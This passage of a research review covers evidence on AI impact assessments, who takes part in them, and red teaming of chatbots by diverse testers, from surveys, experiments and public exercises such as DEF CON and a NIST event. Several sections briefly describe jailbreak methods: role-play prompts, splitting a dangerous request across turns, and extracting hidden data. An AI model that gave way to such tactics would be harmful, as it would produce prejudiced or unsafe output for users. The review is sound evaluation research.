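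About 36 respondents said their system affected the public, and five respondents involved the public. Even if all five were among those 36, only about one in seven respondents whose system affected the public involved them. The same calculation for affected non-users gives at most about a third.

Respondents' reasons for involving outsiders were mostly commercial. More than half wanted to understand people's needs, and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give affected people some control. These aims can overlap, since a tool that is easier to use may also be safer. But commercial aims give a company little reason to consult rejected applicants, because they will never buy the interview tool.

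The timing of participation also reflects commercial interests, as companies find time for early consultation when they see a financial reason for it. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which take place once the system has a purpose and a basic design. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its users or other affected people. Management or a client usually set the objectives. By contrast, *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations abandon AI projects, notes that businesses often consult stakeholders while planning a project to make sure it will succeed with clients and make money.

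Even when staff find a problem, managers may not want to hear about it. One interviewee in the Kallina study identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the possible bad press. The same person felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". An interviewee had described similar pressure to Groves and colleagues more than two years before the Kallina paper appeared. Two people cannot show how common such pressure is, but it does happen, and a published summary of a consultation would probably not reveal it.

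The survey has its own weaknesses. Most respondents were men, and most were based in the UK. Ninety-nine of the 130 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers could not filter for AI practitioners there, so they relied on related skills and screening questions.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Red teaming raises a similar question about who takes part, because someone has to decide what counts as bad behaviour. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of prompts for attacking language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although a few had worked with such experts on other projects.

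Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search for prompts that make a model misbehave. They judged their methods largely by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. This is a sensible way to find many failures quickly, but it assumes someone has already defined what counts as a failure.

The definitions often came from earlier datasets. Ten participants reused existing data along with its creators' categories of harm. Others relied on their own judgement. One participant's team, building a dataset about stigmas, read papers and asked people for examples, but kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. If the team didn't think of stammering as a stigma, for example, they would drop it at this stage.

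Some participants were aware of the problem. One, who was working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country. Another said that machines could not reliably judge some outputs, such as instructions for making poison gas, and that professionals would have to check them for accuracy.

Nineteen participants also tested only single exchanges, in which the model answers one prompt. Such tests miss harms that build up over a conversation, such as when a user hides a dangerous request by splitting it into several harmless-looking questions.

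Other researchers reuse these datasets, which spreads the same idea of harm beyond the original projects. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry and only three agreed to take part, so the study provides little evidence about red teaming inside companies. Some large developers do recruit specialists from other fields, as OpenAI does for its Red Teaming Network.

### Projects outside the big companies

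Participation looks much stronger in Mushkani's catalogue of 131 projects. Affected people or front-line staff took part in evaluation in 57 of them, and communities led 39. Only six were classed as public consultation. By contrast, most of the 80 research projects reviewed by Delgado and colleagues only consulted people.

The difference is at least partly due to selection, because Mushkani's narrow definition excludes the weakest forms of participation. He also focused on public, civic and humanitarian work, often led by universities and non-profits, and searched mainly in English and German. He warns that the numbers apply only to his collection and are not estimates of how common such projects are.

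The catalogue shows that affected people can help evaluate AI systems in many settings. They were much less likely to take part in the technical work. Only 16 projects involved them in training a model, and nine in developing one. This may be because few participants have the skills, but it also means somebody else usually decides how to turn their views into software.

Academic projects have trouble reaching affected people too. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 participatory AI projects found their participants, and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited a system's users or people who created its data. Some deliberately left out groups that were hard to reach or less directly involved. For example, one team designing a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients.

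Kim and colleagues also found that many projects did not record important details of how they recruited people. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether "community members" were strangers who answered an advertisement or friends of the research team. University researchers often omit this information even though they have to publish their methods, so a company report that mentions "diverse testers" deserves at least as much caution.

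### Why "we do this" overstates practice

People who agree to take part in these studies tend to care about the subject. Groves and colleagues sought out people with an interest in participation, and Kallina and colleagues mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting. If a practice is rare even among these participants, it is probably rarer still among people who ignored the invitation, so findings of rarity are more convincing. Findings that a practice is common are less so, which is a problem for the Future of Privacy Forum's study in particular.

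People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. A privacy manager who says her company does not assess its AI systems is admitting that she may not be doing her job. Anonymity protects her from her employer, but she may still want to impress the interviewer or think well of herself.

Some pressures could instead make practice look worse than it is. Staff who work on AI ethics may emphasise failures because they want a bigger budget, and confidentiality rules may stop people from describing good work. These pressures probably affect long interviews more than surveys, where respondents can quickly tick "yes".

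Vague definitions may cause the most trouble. Berrick notes that "AI impact assessment" has no common definition, and that some governments use it interchangeably with "risk assessment" while others distinguish the two. The term "participation" is just as vague. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested that releasing a model as open source might count as participation, since anyone can then work on it.

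Suppose a survey asks 100 developers whether they assess the impact of their AI systems, and 80 say yes. Of those 80, 30 might be thinking of a privacy form and 20 of an assessment they once did for their best-known product. Even if everyone answered honestly, the survey would report 80% when only 30% of the developers routinely assess their systems.

Better questions would reduce the error. A survey could ask about one system, as Kallina and colleagues did, and then ask when the team last assessed it, who outside the company saw the results and what changed afterwards. Picking the system at random would prevent respondents from choosing the one they are proudest of.

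### How common each practice is

None of the studies gives a reliable percentage of developers that carry out impact assessments, so only a rough judgement is possible. Most large companies with legal and privacy departments probably carry out a written assessment for at least their riskier AI systems, while start-ups probably do so much less often. The number of assessments that examine harm to people rather than risks to the company is even harder to estimate.

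The trend may also have slowed since most of the research was done. Deng and colleagues found that companies often set up procedures because they expected regulation. Since Berrick wrote his report, Colorado has repealed its assessment requirement and the EU has postponed its own, so a manager asking for money to assess AI systems now has a weaker case. Companies may keep procedures they have already paid for, but nobody seems to have measured this.

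How common participation is depends on what counts as participation. Testing products with users is common, and 58% of Kallina and colleagues' respondents involved users at some point. Only 11% involved affected people who were not users, and 4% involved the general public. These figures cover any involvement in development, from an early conversation to a final test, so the share of developers that let affected non-users help evaluate a system must be lower than 11%. The share that let them influence its release is probably very small.

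## Experiments on whether impact assessments help people foresee harm

Interviews can show whether a company writes impact assessments, but experiments are better for testing whether writing one helps people foresee harm. Such experiments are rare. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled ones in their review of industry studies. The experiments below include one on students and several published after the review's cut-off. Overall, they suggest that good prompts and examples help people think of more possible harms. None measured whether a product became safer.

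### Students filling in three templates

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three existing impact assessment templates on 38 students in a university course on AI and society. The templates came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US Chief Information Officers Council, a group of federal technology officials. Students worked in teams, with each student playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Half the teams assessed a lifelike video chatbot with no fixed purpose, and the other half a version that interviews job applicants. Students answered the same questions before and after the assessment, and the whole exercise took place in an 80-minute class.

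Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94.

The wording of the templates affected which harms students noticed. After the exercise, five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern, while nobody who had used the other two forms did. Several students who had used the US form, the only one that asked about under-18s, started worrying about children. Some students also raised effects that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses.

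So prompts help people foresee harm, but people may well miss a harm that the template leaves out. One student complained that the Canadian form had no question about which groups the system could harm disproportionately.

The study had no group that discussed the product without a template, so the hour of discussion itself may explain some of the changes. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests because the sample was small, and they present the numbers only as suggestive.

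### Whether professionals like the report

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) worked with fourteen AI practitioners and six compliance experts to design a template that draws on the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Eight other practitioners and five other experts then read a completed report about an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings, along with a more basic report on the same app. They rated both reports against 12 statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

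The new report averaged about 4 for completeness, breadth, and adaptability to different uses and roles. It scored higher than the basic report on completeness and breadth, and both scored well on ease of use.

However, the two reports contained nearly the same information. The basic one grouped the risks differently and left out the benefits. Participants judged the presentation of harms that other people had identified, and did not have to find any themselves. These ratings could help a company choose a form that its staff won't resent, but a report with a serious omission would also score well if its readers didn't notice it.

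### Showing developers examples of harm

Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. While they work, it shows them news stories about related AI failures and uses a language model to suggest how the application might be used, whom it might affect and what harm it might cause.

*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool of the same name on 42 Google employees. Participants first listed the harms that an email summariser might cause, without any help. They then assessed a toxicity classifier using Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on harm modelling with a list of harm types. The researchers assigned 14 people to each aid at random, subject to their availability. Finally, participants assessed an article summariser, again without help.

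People who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first, those who had used the simpler version named 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. This is discouraging for ordinary assessments, because the guide was the closest of the three to what companies already use. The researchers suspect that using the guide tired some people, leaving them with less energy for the last task. The guide did lead more participants to start by considering who would use the product and how, instead of technical faults.

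People can name more harms without finding more important ones. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and neither average changed significantly. But the raters barely agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For example, three raters gave severity scores of 1, 3 and 4 out of 4 to one participant's suggestion that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

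People who volunteer for such studies may also care more about harm than their colleagues do. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reach people who would not normally volunteer. They first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, where staff largely ignored the assessment templates. One team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

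Nahar and colleagues then recruited 29 practitioners through advertisements about evaluating machine learning in general, and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant assessed a project of their own against two fairness goals from Microsoft's guide. They worked on the first goal unaided. For the second, they saw two short stories a language model had written about harms their system might cause. Some participants got plain stories and others got "sticky" ones, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, maintenance software delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

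| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes on first goal, no stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second goal, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named for first goal | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms named for second goal | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm for second goal | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The stories were about the same length and both groups saw their stories second, so neither reading time nor practice explains the difference. The sticky group had named fewer categories at first, which left it more room to add new ones, but the gap is large. The plain stories made almost no difference, so a company that asks a chatbot for generic examples of harm may get little from them.

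Still, the improvement was one extra harm per person. Sticky stories might also draw attention away from likely harms and toward dramatic ones. A language model judged 89% of the sticky stories relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the plain stories.

### Assessing with a language model's help

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) made the most direct comparison of assessments with and without help from AI in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They held ten workshops with 54 people from universities and companies. Six teams assessed a chatbot companion and four assessed a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams for each product could ask an AI assistant, based on GPT-4.1, to suggest ideas, sort them into groups or find related incidents.

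For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed 48% more "impacts", which include benefits and mitigations as well as risks. Much of the increase came from benefits, with 68 listed by teams with AI and 29 by teams without it. Teams with AI listed 20% more risks for the chatbot (96 compared with 80), but only four more for the kidney system (46 compared with 42). Govers and colleagues report an overall increase of 22% for the kidney system, but in their published counts, benefits alone increased by 22% and all impacts together by 41%. Each comparison had only two or three teams on each side, so one unusually productive team could account for much of the difference.

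Five raters scored each idea. They judged the chatbot risks that AI-assisted teams came up with to be more plausible, probable and severe, but no more original. For the kidney system, the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to the product, but no more plausible, probable or severe. Govers and colleagues suggest that teams need to know a subject well to build on the AI's suggestions. Later models may do better on specialised products than GPT-4.1 did.

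People also tended to list more risks to society and more long-term risks than the AI, which mostly listed risks from the model's own capabilities. The researchers got this impression from reading the ideas and did not measure the difference. With the interview tool, for example, an AI might list errors in transcribing speech, while a person might ask what happens to a rejected applicant when every employer in town uses the same tool. In the Farsight study, the AI's suggestions led some people to think more about knock-on effects and about people who do not use the product, so AI help doesn't always narrow the discussion.

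Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so the trial does not show how good an assessment would be if a model drafted all of it. Companies will probably want to try this, since six of the 13 people who judged Bogucka and colleagues' report wanted software to fill it in. But participants in the workshops preferred to think of their own ideas first. One said that people became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure, which is common before a product launch.

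More worryingly, the AI-assisted chatbot teams listed more risks but were less anxious than the other teams and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. Johnson and Heidari's students, by contrast, had become more concerned. Feeling reassured is reasonable if someone is going to carry out the mitigations, but in the workshops these were only notes on a virtual whiteboard. A real team could likewise finish an assessment feeling more comfortable with a product without having changed it.

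Researchers also use language models to judge some of these tools. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes software that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for ones that could happen again with a new product. A language model rated its suggestions above those of a simpler system 86.2% of the time, and the researchers checked a sample of these judgements against human ones. But GPT-4o had also provided the relevance scores used to train the software, so the result partly shows that the software learned what language models rate as relevant. The 21 people who tried RiskLens seemed to consider a broader range of risks. They also pointed out omissions, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, which Tang and colleagues then added.

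### What the measures leave out

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of harms named | Whether people think of more possibilities | Whether the harms are real, or the worst one is on the list |
| Variety of harms | Whether people look beyond the obvious | Harms that the researchers' categories do not cover |
| Expert ratings | Whether the harms seem likely, severe or original to informed readers | What affected people would say, and what happens later |
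| Stated intention to act | Whether the exercise felt important | Whether anyone acts, or has the authority to |

Someone who names only the interview tool's penalty for pauses might help applicants more than someone who names ten other harms in six categories. The first person would still score lower on both the number of harms and the number of categories.

Ratings are supposed to solve this problem, but they depend heavily on the rater. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) had members of the public rate 234 scenarios of harm, with six or seven people rating each. Their ratings varied so much that it was hard to train a language model to predict them. Govers and colleagues' raters agreed much more, but all of them used AI regularly and worked in law or AI engineering. They may have agreed because their similar backgrounds gave them the same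 blind spots.

Researchers could instead describe a real product as it was before launch, ask people to list its possible harms, and count how many list the one that later occurred. The product would have to be obscure enough that participants had not read about the incident, and the incident might be in a language model's training data. This would still be a better test of foresight than asking raters which harms seem likely.

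Nahar and colleagues went furthest in checking whether participants took action. Two months after the session, they surveyed participants about whether they had changed anything in their projects or discussed responsible AI with colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that this survey cannot establish lasting effects. Participants who want to act may also not know how. Several Farsight users complained that the tool identified harms without offering solutions, and one said this was "adding anxiety".

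These experiments partly support the second link in the chain from an assessment to less harm, that the assessment turns up a problem. People given good examples list more possible problems, though it is unclear how many are real. The experiments cannot support the first link, that someone does the assessment properly, because the researchers organised the sessions and usually sat with participants or paid them. Nahar and colleagues' observations suggest that in practice people often don't do the assessment properly. The experiments did not test the last three links, since no participant had to persuade a manager to delay a release.

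### A trial that would settle more

A large developer could test the whole chain by taking several hundred early-stage products and randomly assigning each team either to complete an impact assessment or to follow the usual development process without one. Teams would learn their assignment at the start, so the trial would also capture any faults they avoided because they knew an assessment was coming.

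Before launch, a panel would compare each product's first and final designs and score the changes that affect people's safety or rights. Someone would first remove every mention of an assessment from the documents so that the panel would not know which teams had done one. For the interview tool, the panel might record that the developer had stopped scoring pauses.

The company would then count incidents for a year or more. It would have to monitor all the products the same way, because a team that has just listed 20 possible harms may be quicker to notice and report one. Complaints from outside the company would be a useful check, and a second blind panel could grade how serious each incident was.

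The number of products a trial needs depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose that 30% of teams would make an important safety change without an assessment and 50% would with one. About 90 products in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level. Serious incidents are rarer, so if assessments halved the share of products with one from 10% to 5%, the trial would need about 430 products in each group. It would need more if the company assigned whole departments to the same group to stop teams in different groups from sharing ideas.

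These numbers are within reach for companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which each carry out thousands of reviews a year.

No developer appears to have published such a trial. One obstacle is that skipping the assessment for a high-risk product would be irresponsible and sometimes illegal. But a company could limit the trial to lower-risk products, or randomly assign half its teams to the standard form and half to an improved version, for instance with sticky stories or interviews with affected people. The second design would show whether the improvements help, but not whether the standard form does.

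The incentives are probably a bigger obstacle. If the assessments proved useless, the company would have evidence against a process it advertises to customers and regulators. If they worked, anyone harmed by a product that wasn't assessed could ask why the company had left it out. Either result could be used in court, so a company's lawyers may prefer not to run the trial. A company might also run the trial and keep the results private.

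Deng and colleagues call for researchers to evaluate such interventions inside real workflows and over longer periods, which requires a company's cooperation. The easiest time for a trial is when a company is changing its process anyway. For example, when Meta began replacing human reviews with automated ones, it could have switched randomly chosen teams first and compared their products with those of the other teams.

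## Experiments and public exercises on what diverse participants add

The usual argument for inviting diverse testers is that they notice problems other people miss. Experiments show fairly clearly that people from different groups sometimes judge the same output differently, but there is much less evidence that they find different faults. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on principles that members of the public had written.

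### Judging the same output

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and the researchers counted a yes to any question as a rating of unsafe. They discarded the work of 19 careless raters, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most such projects.

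Some conversations divided the raters sharply. In one, a user mentioned lynching and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

The average differences were smaller. Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, covering 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model accounts for differences in how strict the raters were and how bad the conversations were. Neither race nor gender made much clear difference on its own, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. Comparing only men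 with women would have missed both results. Age also mattered, but Homan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether older raters were stricter or more lenient.

A diverse crowd can be more lenient than a company's own staff. In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts saw a problem that the majority did not in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. If a company replaced its experts with a majority vote of a diverse crowd, it would probably flag fewer conversations.

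In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, tested more directly whether it matters that a rater belongs to the group under discussion. In January 2024 they paid 225 people to attack one of Google's chatbots, producing 8,360 conversations. Many of the attackers were told to make the chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group then judged most of these conversations, and people outside it judged some for comparison.

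| Measure | Members of the group | Other people | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech conversations judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, only the result for judging hate speech is convincing, and the effect is modest. Across both rules, members of the group flagged 45% of conversations and other people flagged 39%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%.)

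In their written reasons, members of the group objected more often than outsiders did to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which praise a group for a supposed talent. Outsiders were more likely to accept a reply because it came with a disclaimer, but they also seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment. Each set of raters saw some problems that the other did not, so a developer that used only members of the group would also miss some.

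### How a majority vote hides a minority's judgement

Developers usually need a single label for each output, and a majority vote is the simplest way to get one. Suppose the developer of the interview tool adds a chatbot that coaches applicants, and the chatbot advises a user who stammers to "just relax and speak normally". The developer asks 100 people whether this advice is safe.

| Raters | Number | Called the answer unsafe | Share |
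| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who do not stammer | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| People who stammer | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Everyone | 100 | 26 | 26% |

The answer is labelled "safe" by 74 votes to 26, even though the developer recruited a diverse pool and most of the people the answer could hurt called it harmful. If the developer trains the chatbot on these labels, the chatbot will learn to give answers like this one to people who stammer.

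Recruiting more diverse raters would do little to solve this. If each group kept voting as it had, people who stammer would have to make up more than half the pool to change the result. With a more typical three raters per answer, drawn at random from the same pool, about 73% of the answers would have no rater who stammers.

If the developer reports each group separately, the gap between 20% and 80% is obvious. The developer could then require a person to review any answer that most members of any group call unsafe. The reviewer might still approve the answer, but would know who objected.

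Reporting each group separately gives noisy results when the groups are small. If eight out of ten participants who stammer object to an answer, the true share among people who stammer could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the developer checks 20 separate groups of ten people, and the true rate of objection is 20% in all of them, at least one group would still reach six objections by chance for about 12% of answers.

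Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to tell real differences from luck. They argue that a majority vote "inadvertently marginalizes minority perspectives", and propose a measure called the group association index:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of about 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, so the group has no distinct view. A higher value means that they agree with each other more than with outsiders. To test whether a high value could be due to chance, the researchers randomly shuffle the demographic details among the raters many times and recalculate the index each time. If the shuffled data rarely produce such a high value, the group's distinct view is probably real.

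Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to the 350 chatbot conversations and to a set of social media posts that about 4,300 people had rated for offensiveness. Some groups had distinct views, but which ones depended on the task, so a developer can't use one list of groups for every test. The method also works only for groups that the developer has thought to ask about. For example, a developer couldn't learn what people who stammer think from either set of ratings unless someone had recorded which raters stammer.

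Another option is to keep the raters' reasons. In the STAR study, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations before giving a rating. The third rater usually weighed both arguments instead of siding with one. This process is slower than a vote, but it can give one person's good argument more weight than a single vote would.

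### Finding faults that others miss

Raters judge faults that someone else has already found, which is easier than finding them. For the interview tool, the hard part is thinking of stammering as a possible problem.

STAR also provides the best evidence on whether members of a targeted group are better at finding faults. They carried out about half of the attacks, and other people carried out the rest. All participants were paid at least a living wage. Members of the targeted group were no more successful than other people, as the last two rows of the first table show. If anything, they were slightly worse at getting the model to break the assigned rule.

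This finding seriously challenges the idea that affected people make better testers, but it doesn't settle the question. Every attacker received instructions that named the group and the type of harm, so outsiders did not have to think of either. Group members' main advantage may be knowing what to test for, and the instructions gave everyone that information. The researchers also compared how often attacks succeeded, not which faults they revealed. Two groups could both succeed 30% of the time while finding quite different faults.

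A smaller study looked in detail at how people test a chatbot for prejudice against themselves. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Korean university KAIST, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard these universities as inferior, and their graduates can face discrimination when looking for work or a partner. After some training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a popular chatbot express this prejudice.

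Participants struggled at first but improved quickly after one success. They adapted the researchers' general templates using things they had heard at work, online or from relatives. Their most common strategy was to ask the chatbot to play a prejudiced character. They also used their own discomfort as a guide, pressing further when a reply reminded them of a real humiliation.

Participants made 82 attempts, and rated 52 of them as successful and 14 as unclear. Some faults were subtle. The chatbots often assumed that regional graduates were less able, or described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. In 17 replies, the chatbots added prejudices that the participant had not mentioned. Participants also objected when a chatbot advised people to overcome discrimination through their own efforts, which an outsider might have found encouraging.

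Several participants said that only someone with this background would notice such things, which is plausible. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether 20 graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul would have done as well. Those graduates might also know the prejudice well, as members of the group it favors. The participants also judged their own success, and someone who has spent ten minutes trying to provoke a chatbot may be inclined to see its answer as offensive.

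### What testing does to the testers

The participants in the Korean study paid a psychological price. They filled in questionnaires just before and just after the 45 minutes.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma against their group | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their group, including how others see it | Fell | 0.47 |
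| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The fall in regard for the group only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some began to believe what the chatbot told them. One participant thought the chatbot's replies represented society's views, because society had supplied its training data. People who put in more effort tended to have a worse change in self-esteem, so the most committed testers may be harmed the most.

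The participants also described benefits. Many were proud of their successful attacks and felt they were protecting others like them. They had thought of chatbots as helpers, and now saw how easily a user could make one express prejudice. Fourteen of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short. These accounts are encouraging, but participants gave them to the researchers in interviews straight afterwards, and none of the questionnaires measured a sense of control or agency.

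A company could easily do more harm than this study did. The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, paid people in full even if they stopped early, monitored them for distress, and ended with a meditation break and a debriefing. A paid tester might do the same work for eight hours a day with none of these protections. Some of the distress may be unrelated to the testers' identity, since reading abuse for 45 minutes would upset most people. The study can't separate that distress from distress tied to identity, and it had no later survey to show how long either lasted.

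Kim and colleagues recommend that companies credit testers for getting good replies from a chatbot as well as bad ones. Red teaming usually credits testers only for bad replies, such as insults. The researchers also suggest teaching testers beforehand that a chatbot's confident tone does not make it a reliable guide to what society thinks.

### Helping to write the test

Participants can also help decide what a test should measure. Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *It Doesn’t Know Anything About my Work*, involved factory workers in evaluating an AI assistant that their workplace had deployed. They found that the workers' knowledge of the job gave a more accurate picture of how well the assistant performed in practice and helped to improve the assistant. This makes sense, because a general test of language ability won't show whether an answer is useful to someone working at a particular machine.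 But the workers were users of the assistant, and companies already involve users fairly often. The study is weaker evidence about involving people who are affected by a system but don't use it.

In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) asked people to check a definition of harm before anyone built a test from it. The harm was "erasure", roughly speech that weakens a social group by ignoring or denying its differences, suffering or existence. Experts had already written the definition and listed 12 patterns of erasure, such as denying that a group's persecution was serious.

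The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, held six workshops in New York with a total of 23 people. Participants gave their own examples and definitions, then labelled sample statements, and only then saw the experts' version. This order was sensible because people who see a finished definition tend to say it looks fine. Even so, the participants mostly gave general approval once they saw the experts' version.

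They largely agreed with the experts, but pointed out several gaps:

- Failing to credit a group for something it created, such as a game or a scientific discovery, was missing from the list.
- Some erasure appears only across many answers. One love story about a man and a woman is harmless, but a chatbot that never writes any other kind may not be.
- The experts' list treated exclusion as erasure, but participants thought this depended on who was excluding whom. For example, they did not object to a support group for members of a minority.

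A test that scores one answer at a time can't detect the second gap, and most of the red-teaming researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested only single exchanges.

The workshop participants came up with no examples for six of the experts' 12 patterns, although they accepted these patterns as erasure when they saw them. This suggests that a developer would get the best definition by using both groups. However, the researchers did not build a test from the revised definition, so it is unclear whether the changes would catch more faults. The 23 participants were also mostly young and politically liberal, and about half used AI in their work, so a different group might have objected to different things.

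### Large public exercises

Some events have let hundreds or thousands of people attack AI models. The best known took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. According to the organisers' report, about 2,200 people tested eight language models from leading companies. They produced over 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted about 2,700 of them, or roughly 15%, as successful attacks.

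Participants got models to make mistakes in arithmetic, state false facts about geography and law, reveal information they were supposed to hide, and produce biased answers. Many of the successful methods, such as asking for a story or a role-play or stating something false as if it were true, did not look like hacking. Ordinary users could therefore produce the same faults by accident.

The organisers brought in students from community colleges so that not all participants would be security professionals. But the published results do not compare what people from different backgrounds found. The topics participants explored also depended heavily on the event's design. Weidinger and colleagues grouped sampled conversations from several exercises by subject. Of 3,883 from DEF CON, 494 fell into a group about personal and financial data and 80 into one about racism. In a similar-sized sample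 from their own study, STAR, the figures were 7 and 645. The DEF CON challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, while the instructions in STAR often named a racial group.

In late 2024, Singapore's government ran a challenge on cultural bias in nine Asian countries. Fifty-four specialists in subjects such as language and culture took part in person, and others joined online. Participants tried to get biased responses from four language models, in English and in their own languages. The models produced stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, religion and people from particular regions. More than two-thirds of the successful attempts were in languages other than English, but that figure partly reflects how many attempts people made in each language, so it does not prove that the models were worse in those languages.

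Background matters most clearly for language, because someone who cannot read Thai will not find a stereotype in a Thai answer. It is less clear whether the specialists found more than other Thai speakers would have. Still, the challenge remained useful for longer than most, since it produced data for building new tests. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the Singaporean government is following up on the areas it identified.

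Kennedy and colleagues also describe two American exercises from late 2024. Several of them worked for Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped to run all three events. The first was an online exercise for NIST, and any adult living in the United States could enter. It had 457 participants, who tried to make three models fail in fairly everyday ways:

- giving harmful advice about food;
- making factual errors in travel plans;
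- revealing the plots of films and television programmes.

The second exercise took place at a security conference that October. Four organisations submitted products for testing, including one that makes videos from text. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online exercise, who came from a range of cultures and professions. Selecting by score works well for finding people who are skilled at breaking chatbots, but poorly for finding people who know what a product does to their community, because the online exercise didn't test for that.

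The testers also assessed a NIST guide to the risks of generative AI by using it to plan their attacks. The government could have learned from this whether its list of harms was useful in practice. Kennedy and colleagues say their presentation covers the results of both exercises, but their paper does not include any results or name the government partner in the second exercise.

*Wired* magazine reported in August 2025 that the partner was NIST, and that NIST had finished a report on the exercise but never published it. The testers had found 139 new ways to make the products misbehave, including by spreading misinformation and leaking personal data. They also found some of the guide's categories too vague to use. According to *Wired*'s sources, NIST held back this and other AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The companies that submitted products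 may have received the findings, but other developers could not learn from them, and the public could not check whether anyone had fixed the faults.

In all of these exercises, the organisers counted faults but did not systematically compare who found them. A count of 139 or 2,700 shows that many people with time and encouragement can find many faults, but not that the variety of people mattered, because 2,200 similar people might have found nearly as many.

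### A model trained on the public's principles

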